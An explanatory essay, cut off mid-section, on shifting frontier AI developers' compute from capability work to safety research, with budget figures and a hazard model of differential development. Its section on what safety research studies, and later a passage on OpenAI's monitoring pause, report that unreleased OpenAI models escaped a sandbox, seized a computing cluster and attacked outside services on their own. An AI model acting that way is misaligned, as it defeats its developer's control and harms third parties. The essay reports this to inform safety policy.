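# Moving AI research budgets from faster capabilities to understanding security problems

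## What is being divided, and what does moving it mean?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI systems. Most of their research aims to make these systems more capable. A smaller part examines how the systems fail, how outsiders attack or misuse them, and how a system might escape its developer's control. Economists usually call the first kind capability research and the second safety research. Both need the same chips and many of the same people, so more of one can mean less of the other.

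Proposals to shift resources from advancing AI capabilities to understanding security problems have become common. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to "pace" automated AI development. IFP, an American policy institute, suggested that pacing could mean encouraging companies, through policy, to move computing power and talent out of a research activity once it crosses a threshold of severe risk. Those resources would go either to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. These two uses are quite different, and it matters a lot which one receives the resources.

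### Three uses for the same chips

Computing power, or compute, is the input that developers compete for hardest. They can measure it in chip-hours, one chip running for one hour, with a conversion rate between faster and slower chips. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, sorts a frontier developer's compute into three uses. Serving customers means running finished models for the people and firms that pay to use them, for instance to get a program written. Capability research covers the training of more powerful models and experiments with new ways of building them. Safety research tries to lower the chance that the models do harm. If x, s and i are the shares going to capability research, safety research and customers, then

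x + s + i = 1,

and any rise in s has to come out of x or i. Gan starts from 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. These are a modeller's round numbers, and real shares differ between developers and from one year to the next.

A company's actual accounts would need more categories. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) includes a sample disclosure with invented figures: 64 percent for capability research, 19 percent for serving customers, 2 percent for customer traffic that later feeds into training, 4 percent for research with little effect on capabilities, 4 percent for programs that check for misuse, and 7 percent idle. The idle share covers spare machines, downtime and newly delivered racks not yet switched on.

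Capability research can be defined by purpose, as work meant to make AI systems more capable, or by effect, as work that does make them more capable. Dean and Larsen use effect, and count any compute that improves capabilities as "capabilities", even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, similarly favor a broad definition, and would rather include a harmless project than miss one that improves capabilities. They acknowledge that the simplest rule meeting their criteria would count everything an AI company does as capabilities, but reject it partly because companies should be able to spend their remaining compute on safety. A strict definition makes sense for a legal cap, since companies would have a strong incentive to relabel their projects. Purpose is a more natural test for a funder deciding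 what to support, and it matches the ordinary meaning of "capability research" and "safety research".

### Money, compute and researchers' time

A budget can be measured in money, compute or working hours, and a shift in one may not show up in the others. The research group Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 costs at $9.7 billion: $4.1 billion for research compute, $2.7 billion for the compute that served customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else, which the available figures did not separate. This breakdown does not distinguish safety from capability spending. A safety researcher's salary is counted under staff and other costs, while the compute for their experiments is counted under research compute.

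Compute figures capture large training runs better than they capture other work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish three things, including compute allocation. The company cautioned, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so its share of compute does not measure the whole safety effort. If a developer moves thirty people from model training to studying how intruders might break into its systems, the division of its researchers' time changes noticeably, but its compute allocation may hardly change, particularly if the training runs continue without those thirty.

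*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) calls for separate measures of headcount, how researchers spend their hours, how compute is distributed, and the share of research spending that goes to capital, because each measure has blind spots that the others partly cover.

Automation is blurring the difference between compute and labour. By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to IT之家. Where an AI agent does the research, compute allocated to safety supplies the labour as well as running the experiments. That should make compute a better measure of safety effort than it used to be, though still a partial one.

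Extra funding can also take longer to add compute than to add staff. Gan cites Anthropic's registration statement with the US securities regulator, in which the company reports that it gets most of its compute through multi-year commitments made well before the chips go into use, and that demand has historically exceeded capacity. A company that receives a grant today can hire a researcher within months, but it may not be able to buy any extra chip time this year. In that case, the new researcher's experiments have to run on chips that someone else in the company was using.

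### What safety research finds out

Security understanding, the knowledge that safety research produces, covers three kinds of problems, and IFP's account of current risks includes an example of each.

- **Attacks on a model.** A thief may copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished system. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. IFP wants US agencies to agree on guidelines against such theft and to try them out in a government facility. Research has to establish which routes a thief could take and which defences close them.
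- **Misuse.** Models available in 2026 can design working viral genomes, and they outperform human virologists on questions about fixing complicated laboratory protocols. The thing to learn is how much real help a malicious person would get, and whether a model's refusals hold up under pressure.
- **A model acting against its developer's intentions.** In July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software. They took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. No outsider asked them to. Here researchers need to know what led the models to do it and what would have caught them sooner.

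Most authors call all of this "safety research", and some call it "safety and security research". The wider label also includes work on training models to follow instructions reliably, which produces methods as much as understanding.

Running safeguards from day to day is different from research. Anthropic, for example, updates its usage policy, operates classifiers (programs that flag suspicious use), pays outsiders who find security flaws, and takes reports of "jailbreaks", the tricks by which users get a model to ignore its rules. Dean and Larsen list classifiers separately from research. This is useful because a classifier that checks every customer request costs more as requests increase, whether or not anyone learns anything from it, while a research project ends with a finding that other people can use. The two do overlap, since a bug bounty on a classifier can turn up a weakness nobody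 knew about. But if a developer's "safety spending" doubles because its customer traffic doubled, its research has not doubled, and a budget rule that combines the two would hide the difference.

### Earmarks, and what they push aside

An earmark is money or compute that the recipient may use only for a stated purpose. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose earmarking compute. A law might require developers to give at least 25 percent of their compute to safety research whose code and outputs they publish, and at least 70 percent to outside customers.

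Whether an earmark grows with a company's compute depends on its wording. In 2023, Gan recalls, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured up to then, over four years, to superintelligence alignment (keeping AI systems far more capable than humans in line with human intentions). That amount is fixed, so if the company's total compute keeps growing, the pledge becomes a smaller share of it, even if honoured in full. A required share of current compute would grow with the total.

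Fungibility here means that the recipient of an earmark can offset it by withdrawing its own money from the same purpose. For example, a foundation might pay for five safety researchers at a developer, which then stops paying for three of those it already had. Compute is easy to shift in this way. Anthropic's registration statement, which Gan quotes, describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. But the company also warns there that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated equipment that suits them poorly, which would limit how freely it can move compute. Researchers' time is fungible too. Chan and colleagues observe that AI tools could free researchers to spend more hours on oversight, but add in a footnote that the researchers might in practice spend those hours advancing capabilities.

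Additionality is the part of an earmark that raises total safety spending above what it would otherwise have been. In the foundation example, this is two researchers out of five. Displacement is the fall in capability spending that one extra unit of safety spending causes. People often confuse the two, but a grant can be wholly additional and displace nothing if safety research grows while capability research continues as before.

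### Where five more units can come from

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, split as in Gan's starting case, and wants to raise safety research from 5 units to 10. The extra five units can come from three places.

| Source of the five units | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 5 | 45 | 100 |
| Capability research | 45 | 10 | 45 | 100 |
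| Customers | 50 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| New money | 50 | 10 | 45 | 105 |

Safety research gets the same ten units in each case. The change is a reallocation in the strict sense, from making AI more able to understanding how it goes wrong, only if capability research gives up the five units. Each unit safety research gains is then one that capability research loses. If customers give up the units, they get slower or scarcer service, and in Gan's model every new capability still arrives on its original date. If new money provides the units, neither capability research nor customers lose any, at least at first. A developer can also combine these sources, and may not know afterwards which combination it chose.

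Percentages can mislead here. With new money, capability research falls from 50 percent of the total to about 48 percent with no loss of chip-hours. Growth can also hide a cut. Gan assumes that a developer's compute doubles every six months, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If a developer grows from 100 units to 200 while cutting capability research from 50 percent to 45 percent, it ends up with 90 units of that research, 40 more than it started with. It has still given up 10 units, because at the old share it would have had 100. Displacement is measured against what would have happened otherwise, so last year's figure is a poor baseline.

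A minimum for safety research does not by itself determine which use of the budget gets cut. The developer with 100 units could meet a minimum of 10 in any of the three ways. But if customers must also get at least 45 units and the total is fixed, the five units have to come from capability research. The proposal by Lifland and colleagues works the same way but is much stricter. It sets minimums of 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, and mostly because of the customer minimum, at most 5 percent remains for capability research and everything else.

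Compute taken from capability research does not necessarily go to safety research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines pacing as intervening to delay when developers build AI of a given capability level. A developer could achieve that delay no matter who received the freed chips. Larsen and Dean (2026) compare their sample disclosure with a paced version, in which the compute that feeds capabilities falls from 66 percent of the total to 20 percent. Of the 46 percentage points freed, 32 go to customers, 7 to safeguard classifiers and 7 to research without significant capability effects. So about a seventh of the freed compute goes toward new understanding. Any other benefit of the scheme comes from delay and from wider access to existing models.

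Anyone weighing such a transfer therefore needs to know what people would learn first and what would be reduced to make room for more safety research. Chan and colleagues point out that the order in which technologies arrive can have significant consequences. Their example is an AI system that finds flaws in software, which both defenders and attackers can use. Much depends on whether defenders have started using it before harmful uses spread. The resources for more safety research might be taken from capability research, customers or the funder's other plans, or the research might grow without taking from anything else. The two questions have to be answered separately. New money might bring security understanding forward by a year without slowing anything down. A deep cut in capability research could delay new capabilities by a year, but nobody might study the security problem any harder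 in that time.

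## How much goes to safety research today?

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work had used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and that AI-driven research had used about 12 percent (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The two shares can overlap, since an AI system can do safety research.

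The figures came out a few days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to slow down together. Anthropic tracks compute because the way it is allocated shows where developers are putting their effort, and because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The company expects its numbers to change if developers do coordinate, so the 6 percent is its share while still competing at its usual pace.

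### What the 6 percent leaves out

The 6 percent is a share of research and development compute. That total excludes chips that serve customers and Anthropic's spending on anything other than compute, including its safety researchers' salaries. The figure also covers all safety work, without a breakdown. Some of that work may be training models to follow instructions more reliably, and it is unclear how much goes to finding out how models fail or how a thief might copy them.

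The share of a company's research that counts as safety depends a lot on how the company sorts projects that make a model both safer and more useful. If it sorted them by purpose and then switched to Dean and Larsen's broader definition of capability research, that share could fall without any change in its work.

A week is also short compared with a big training run, so one week's figure can depend on whether a run is under way. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of research compute a week, 6 of them on safety and 50 on a single run. If that run ends and the next one starts a week later, safety's share rises from 6 to 12 percent in the week between, even though safety research still uses 6 units. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies could publish their allocation every two weeks, which would make such a jump easy to recognize because readers could compare it with other periods.

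The July figures may also be out of date. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes an October finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. If research habits at Anthropic are changing anywhere near as fast, the share in July is weak evidence of the share in December.

### From research compute to the whole company

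Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to a filing with the US securities regulator reported in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The company expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, with about $448 billion of that due before the end of 2030. Its revenue is less certain than these commitments, because most of it depends on how much customers use the models and long-term contracts cover little of it. If customers bought less than expected, Anthropic would have spare chips that it could use for capabilities or safety research.

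In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You (2026) put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023. This spending has grown about fourfold each year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

When the total grows this fast, a share can be a poor guide to the amount of research. If Anthropic's research compute grows in line with its total spending, a constant 6 percent share means that spending on safety compute roughly quadruples each year. If the share fell by half over a year, that spending would still double. This might satisfy someone who cares about how much researchers learn, but not someone who wants safety research to keep up with capability research, which would have grown about fourfold.

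To express the 6 percent as a share of all compute, one needs to know how much compute goes to research. Gan reports that, according to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan doesn't name the company there but quotes Anthropic's filing elsewhere in the paper, so it is probably Anthropic. Not all of the 73 percent is research, because Anthropic also uses its models internally, and the figure may include serving people who use Claude without paying. Epoch AI's cost estimate for 2025 has $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for serving customers, which puts research at about 60 percent. Six percent of 60 percent is 3.6 percent, and 6 percent of 73 percent is 4.4 percent, so safety research probably gets around 4 percent of Anthropic's compute, if the week in July was typical.

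Four percent of nearly $10 billion is a little under $400 million for the quarter. That is close to what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2023.

Safety compute is a smaller share of Anthropic's total costs. Six percent of the research compute is about $250 million, or 2.5 percent of Epoch AI's $9.7 billion total for 2025. Epoch AI based that total on reporting by The Information, a news outlet, about projections that Anthropic called "optimistic" in December 2025. They showed a loss of $5.2 billion, before interest, tax and similar items, on revenue of $4.5 billion. The 2.5 percent estimate applies a 2026 share to 2025 spending, and it leaves out safety researchers' pay, which could easily be as large as their compute bill.

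Safety's share would probably be higher if measured by number of researchers, because safety research tends to need less compute, as Anthropic cautioned. To illustrate with invented ratios, if each safety researcher uses a third as much compute as each capability researcher, 6 percent of the compute supports about 16 percent of the researchers. If they use a fifth as much, it supports about 24 percent.

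| Share of what? | Safety research's share | How it follows from the 6 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 6% | Anthropic's estimate for 13 to 20 July 2026 |
| All compute | About 4% | Research takes 60 to 73 percent of compute |
| All costs, without safety salaries | About 2.5% | $250 million out of $9.7 billion |
| Research staff | About 16% | Assumes a third as much compute per safety researcher |

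All four figures could be true of the same company in the same week. A critic can cite 2.5 percent to make Anthropic look careless, while its press office can cite 16 percent. Comparisons between companies, or between a company and a proposed minimum, only make sense when both percentages are calculated from the same total.

### Other developers

Nobody seems to have published a comparable percentage for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the Chinese developers. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its compute to safety research, but the pledge doesn't show how much the company went on to use.

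Epoch AI's database of AI companies covers revenue, funding, staff and compute, but has no entry for safety. Its breakdown of spending has no safety entry either, and covers only Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the developers for which Epoch found enough data.

For some developers, even total compute is uncertain. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to parent companies with enormous numbers of chips, but as Epoch AI points out, the laboratories don't get all of them. OpenAI's total is easier to estimate. Epoch AI put it at around 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, but outsiders don't know what share of it goes to safety research.

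Epoch AI also keeps a daily archive of job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI. Counting the safety positions in it would show where the two companies plan to grow, though not how many safety researchers they already have. Foundation grants to researchers outside the companies would need a separate count.

*Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, an online reference page, estimates that safety accounts for 5 to 8 percent of Anthropic's costs, or $400 million to $700 million a year, compared with 1 to 3 percent at its competitors. The page labels its cost breakdown as estimated, and the percentages can't be clearly traced to any company's accounts. Epoch AI couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses, and calculating a safety total would require a much finer breakdown. The competitors' figures would require similar detail from several companies.

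Anthropic's 6 percent falls inside the 5 to 8 percent range but doesn't confirm it, because the 6 percent is a share of research compute and the range is a share of all costs. Safety compute made up 2.5 percent of Anthropic's costs in 2025. For safety to have reached 5 to 8 percent in total, the company would have had to spend roughly 8 to 18 percent of its budget for staff and other expenses on safety, which is quite possible. The comparison with competitors is still a guess and shouldn't be used to rank them.

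### OpenAI's monitoring bill

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work added about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covered (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure is easy to misread as the share of OpenAI's budget that goes to safety research. OpenAI said it wouldn't bill customers for the added compute.

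The 20 percent applies only to the work being monitored. If OpenAI monitored a quarter of its compute, its total compute use would rise by 5 percent, or by 2 percent if it monitored a tenth.

Monitoring is an operating cost, like running the classifiers that check customer requests, and it grows with the amount of work monitored, whether or not anyone learns anything from it. A developer with Gan's starting split spends 5 of its 100 units on safety research. If it began monitoring a quarter of its compute at OpenAI's rate, it would spend another 5 units. Counting those units as safety research would make that research appear to have doubled.

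Monitoring can still slow capability research. If it covers training runs and adds 20 percent overhead, a developer with no extra chips can do about 17 percent less training. This moves compute from capabilities to protection but adds little to the understanding of security problems. Researchers may learn something from cases where a monitor catches a model behaving strangely, but the number of cases depends on what the models do, and someone still has to study them.

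When OpenAI announced the monitoring, it also said it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. One reason was that its own models had broken into Hugging Face in July. The other was strong test results on 7 August from an unreleased model, Astra. After those results, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety rules. Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down.

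During the two-week pause, OpenAI strengthened the defences of its research systems and had testers attack them to find weaknesses. It also ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards while the largest run was on hold. The attacks and tests count as safety research, since they were meant to reveal how the systems fail. It is unclear how much compute they used. Even if they had used no more than OpenAI's ordinary safety work, safety's share of compute would have been higher during the pause, because a large part of capability research had stopped.

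### What the laboratories publish

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) compares the publications of three AI developers. In January 2026, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (going back to 2016), 86 from Anthropic's (going back to 2021) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index (which starts in 2023). Finke used a language model, Gemini-Flash-3, to estimate from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then classified each item as safety or not safety and used a statistical model to estimate how each company's safety share had changed over time.

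Anthropic's share clearly fell over the period, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. Finke concluded that people who judged Anthropic and OpenAI only by their current output might rank the two equally, which was surprising given Anthropic's reputation.

The samples are small, however. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so one post can move the share in a typical year by about 17 percentage points. Finke noted in a forum copy of *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* that the companies' 90 percent confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did.

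The three collections may also not be comparable. DeepMind's index has a lower bar for inclusion than the front page of a company's website, and OpenAI seems to be more selective about its posts than Anthropic. A short note counts as much as a project that took twenty people a year. Readers of the forum copy found that Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had not searched. Any safety work that appeared only there was missing from Anthropic's share, and if more of it moved there over the years, that could explain part of the decline. Finke suggested another explanation, that Anthropic's product teams had started publishing more.

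DeepMind does a lot of scientific work that has little to do with its Gemini language models, and it can publish this work freely. These papers lower the share of its papers that are about safety, even if half of its language model researchers work on safety.

The most serious bias is in the opposite direction and affects all three companies. One commenter pointed out that frontier developers are often willing to publish safety research but rarely publish research that would help others build better frontier models. Safety's share of their published language model research is therefore higher than its share of all their language model research, and nobody outside the companies knows by how much. Finke had expected successful capability results to be published after perhaps six months, but the commenter thought most never are.

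Finke later released the model's classifications, so anyone can check them. Finke also proposed a better version that would use research papers instead of blog posts and give more weight to papers with more authors. That would come closer to measuring researchers' time. It would still miss the capability work that companies don't publish, so it would probably still overstate the share of their language model research that goes to safety.

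## How does the split change what is learned first?

Differential technological development means advancing protective technologies ahead of the dangerous ones they guard against. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought some developers would usually evade bans on commercially valuable technologies, but that people could still influence how fast each technology develops and which comes first. In biology, for example, he wanted to increase research on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as much as possible.

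The order of discoveries can matter more than their speed. Suppose thieves work out a new way to copy a model's weights in month 12, and researchers find the defence in month 15. Developers then spend three months without a defence. If all research went at half speed, the dates would be months 24 and 30, and the gap would grow to six months. At double speed it would shrink to six weeks. But if researchers found the defence four months sooner and nothing else changed, there would be no gap.

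Slowing a dangerous technology can make a protective one arrive first, just as speeding up the protective one can. For instance, a well-aligned superintelligence might help people deal with dangerous biotechnology, which is a reason to want the superintelligence first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that slowing the biotechnology would produce that order without speeding up AI.

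It is often unclear which technologies are protective. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) gives the example of a missile shield, which sounds defensive but could tempt the country that owns it to strike first. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth speeding up, and Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way today. He therefore wants independent people to keep reassessing whether a line of work reduces risk. Safety research at an AI developer is easier to classify than a missile shield, but it can still be unclear whether it is protective. A researcher who publishes a new way around a model's refusals helps both the developer and anyone who wants to misuse the model, and the effect on risk depends heavily on which of them acts first.

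### How fast capability grows

Gan put differential technological development into equations. The model follows one developer's progress from an "Automated Coder", an AI that can do all of software engineering, to an AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Gan assumes this takes 18 months at full speed, a judgment by the AI Futures Project, which published the proposal by Lifland and colleagues.

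Capability is an index, F, that runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the endpoint. It rises at the pace

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

where

- t is time in months, so dF/dt is the capability gained per month;
- x is the share of compute that goes to capability research;
- K is the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months, so xK is the compute that capability research actually gets;
- φ(F) is the productivity of that research when the developer's best model has capability F. Models help to build their successors, so Gan lets φ rise tenfold between the start and the endpoint;
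- ε is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan uses ½, which makes the pace proportional to the square root of compute. Four times the compute gives twice the pace.

Suppose the developer halves its capability share from 50 to 25 percent. If the pace scales with the square root of compute, it falls by only 29 percent. With constant total compute, the endpoint would then move from month 18 to month 25.5, compared with month 36 if the pace were proportional to compute. Buying more chips would bring the endpoint sooner.

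Growth shortens the delay further, because the slower developer reaches each later stage when it owns more chips. If research capacity scales with the square root of compute, a constant share of compute gives a capacity that doubles every twelve months. The full-speed developer then accumulates 2^(18/12) − 1, or about 1.83 units of research, by the endpoint at month 18. The slower developer gets only 0.71 times as much out of each month, so it reaches the endpoint when 2^(t/12) − 1 equals 1.83 / 0.71, or about 2.59, which happens at month 22.1. Halving the compute for capability research therefore delays the endpoint by about four months.

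### How fast safety knowledge grows

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which starts at zero:

dS/dt = σ × y(s), with y(s) = ½ + ½ √(s / 0.05)

Here s is the safety share of compute, and σ is the knowledge that a month of research adds at the usual share of 5 percent. The multiplier y(s), which equals 1 at 5 percent, shows how much faster or slower the developer learns at other shares.

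Gan measures knowledge by the protection it gives. A knowledge stock of S multiplies the danger at any given capability and pace by e^(−S), so adding 0.69 to S halves the danger. In the baseline, one month of research at the usual share adds σ = 0.0861 to S, which reduces all later danger by 8.3 percent.

Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, such as what staff learn by studying models that customers already use, and it continues even if the safety share of compute, s, falls to zero. The other half depends on dedicated compute and has diminishing returns. Doubling s from 5 to 10 percent multiplies that half by 1.41, so total learning rises by only about a fifth. Putting all of the developer's compute into safety research, twenty times the usual share, would make learning 2.74 times as fast.

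S is narrower than security understanding in general. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, so a study of weight theft or misuse adds nothing to S unless it also makes that loss less likely. A study that uncovers a serious flaw nobody can fix yet also adds nothing to S, though most people would say the researchers had learned something important.

### How knowledge lowers the hazard

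The hazard, λ, is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The terms in the bracket give the danger before any protection. State risk, h(F), is the monthly danger of operating a model of capability F. Step risk, k(F), is the danger from each unit of capability gained, so multiplying it by the pace gives a monthly figure. The factor e^(−S) scales both down. Adding up λ over the whole period gives the total hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

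In the baseline of the companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the monthly hazard is only 0.0047 when the transition begins, but it reaches 1.20 by the endpoint. (The hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1. A full month at 1.20 would carry about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.) Capability passes the halfway mark only at month 15.1, and three quarters of the total hazard comes after that.

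Most of what matters about the order of learning is therefore how much the developer knows by the last three months.

### Raising safety from 5 to 20 percent

In the baseline, the developer gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. Raising safety to 20 percent takes another 15 percentage points. Quadrupling the safety share doubles the half of learning that depends on compute, so y(s) rises from 1 to 1.5 regardless of where the compute comes from.

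If customers give it up, capability research keeps its 50 percent and the endpoint stays at month 18. Knowledge at the endpoint rises by half, from 1.55 (0.0861 × 18) to 2.33.

If the share moved to safety research comes from capability research, capability research's share falls to 35 percent and its pace at a given capability and date falls by 16 percent. The slower developer then needs 1.83 / 0.837, or about 2.19, units on the research clock and reaches that total at month 20.1. Safety researchers get two more months at the faster rate, and knowledge at the endpoint reaches 2.59.

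The developer could also cut capability research to 35 percent and give the freed compute to customers, leaving safety at 5 percent. The endpoint again moves to month 20.1, but knowledge reaches only 1.73.

| Who gives up 15 points, and who gets them | Endpoint | Knowledge at the endpoint | Danger left at the endpoint, compared with no knowledge | Total hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (baseline) | Month 18 | 1.55 | 21% | 1.39 |
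| Customers, to safety research | Month 18 | 2.33 | 10% | 0.72 |
| Capability research, to safety research | Month 20.1 | 2.59 | 7% | 0.59 |
| Capability research, to customers | Month 20.1 | 1.73 | 18% | 1.22 |

The fourth column is e^(−S), the share of the danger that knowledge has not removed for a given model and pace. The last column applies the hazard functions in Gan's appendix to each split. Taking compute for safety research from customers cuts total hazard by about 48 percent from the baseline, while taking it from capability research cuts total hazard by about 58 percent. Customers lose something either way, and these figures don't show which source takes less from them for each unit of hazard removed.

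In both cases, most of the gain comes from the extra research. The slowdown alone cuts total hazard by about 12 percent, and only if ordinary safety research continues in the meantime. This matters for pacing proposals that would send most of the freed compute to customers, as in the paced version of Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure.

The example can also be read as a change in the order of learning. In the baseline, the developer has 1.55 units of safety knowledge only when it reaches the endpoint. With 20 percent of compute on safety research, it has the same 1.55 units at month 12. Capability is then 0.29 if the compute came from customers, or 0.23 if it came from capability research. In both cases, the developer has this protection while it is still working with much weaker models, rather than only when it has the most dangerous one.

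### Why slowing down can add danger

Slowing down increases state risk but doesn't change step risk. A model in use has new chances every month to act against its developer's intentions, so state risk adds up for as long as the developer stays at that capability level. Step risk comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how much capability increases, so it is the same whether the step takes six months or nine.

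Suppose a developer's current model has a hazard of 0.01 a month and the step to its successor adds 0.05. Without any learning, the total hazard is 0.11 if the step takes six months and 0.14 if it takes nine, so the slower route is more dangerous.

Learning can reverse this. Three more months of research at Gan's baseline rate would reduce the hazard of the step, and all the hazard after it, by about 23 percent. The loss from the extra wait is about 0.03. Ignoring the protection that learning gives during the wait, waiting is worthwhile if the hazard after the step is more than about 0.08. A developer with most of the danger still ahead should be willing to slow down, while one that has nearly finished a dangerous transition may be better off completing it.

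The companion paper shows the same trade-off on a larger scale. A twelve-month pause at the very start, with safety research continuing at its usual share, adds only about 0.018 to total hazard because the first model is relatively harmless. The knowledge gained cuts the later hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. Just before the endpoint, the baseline state risk is about 0.6 a month, so a one-month pause there would add roughly thirty times as much hazard as the whole early pause. It would also prevent very little later hazard, since the model counts none after the endpoint.

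Whether slowing down helps overall therefore depends on how productive safety research is. Gan tests this for a developer that uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research and about 15 percent for safety. At baseline productivity, the benefit of extra learning time is more than five times the harm from extra exposure. At a tenth of that productivity, the harm is larger than the benefit, and moving compute from customers to safety reduces hazard more than moving it from capability research does. The benefit and harm are equal at about 16 percent of baseline productivity.

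In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use the same distinction, calling step risk "transition risk", to argue that faster technological progress often makes civilization safer. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, and civilization has to pass through every level. Faster progress means less time at each level, so it lowers the total risk if the hazard eventually falls toward zero. If the hazard never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and it is also certain eventually if civilization stays at a risky level.

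They say this holds only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together, and they give an example where only technology speeds up. Suppose the hazard equals the level of technology times a safety factor that shrinks over time as 1/(1 + t)², however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the hazard summed over all time is 2, and civilization has a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. If technology instead grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the sum grows without limit and the chance of surviving forever falls to zero.

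A shift in an AI budget resembles this example much more than it resembles general economic growth, because it is meant to change one speed relative to the other. In Gan's baseline, safety knowledge accumulates with calendar time. Better models make capability research ten times as productive but don't help safety research at all, so slowing capability gives safety researchers time to catch up. The assumption that better models don't help safety research is one of the least convincing parts of the baseline. Claude models already lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work, and some of that is presumably safety research. If better models speed up safety research too, a developer that delays those models also delays some of its safety findings, and slowing down is worth less than the table indicates.

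### Why early safety research goes further

Knowledge protects only against danger that comes after it is gained, so knowledge gained in the first month protects against more than knowledge gained in the last. Gan concludes from this, and from the cost of compute to customers, that a developer should do more of its safety research early, relative to the compute it gives customers.

In the baseline, though, a finding loses little of its protective value until quite late. At month 12, about 89 percent of the total hazard is still ahead, so a finding made then does nearly nine tenths as much good as the same finding made on the first day. At month 15 it still does about three quarters as much.

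The larger difference is in what customers lose. At month 12 the developer has four times as many chips as at the start, and its models are better, so each percentage point of compute does more for customers. On Gan's assumptions, customers lose about 2.7 times as much from giving up a point at month 12 as from giving it up on the first day, after discounting. Safety researchers learn no more from that point than they would have a year earlier.

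Together these forces lower the ratio of safety compute to customer compute over time. Growth in compute, net of discounting, is enough to lower it by at least 10 percent a month whenever the developer is free to adjust both shares. The best schedule Gan found for customer-funded safety research starts with more than a third of all compute on safety, then lowers that share in steps to the 5 percent minimum, which it reaches around month 15, when capability is 0.5. This schedule cuts total hazard by about 17 percent compared with a constant safety share that leaves customers equally well off.

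The result is about safety relative to customers. It doesn't show how safety should change relative to capability research, which can rise or fall at the same time.

One objection is that researchers can't study a model that doesn't exist yet. Early work might concern weaknesses that later models don't share, and later models might reveal far more. Gan's equations can account for this by letting σ rise with capability. For the ratio to rise instead of fall, safety research would have to become at least 3.16 times as productive between the start and the endpoint, and even that might not be enough. Gan tests a threefold rise, which never reverses the result. Waiting also becomes more attractive if old findings lose value as models get stronger, for example if a finding made at the start keeps only half its protective value at the endpoint. Rising productivity and fading knowledge together could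 make it better to do more safety research later.

### The assumptions behind the timing

Gan names three modelling choices that produce the early schedule. Each is open to dispute.

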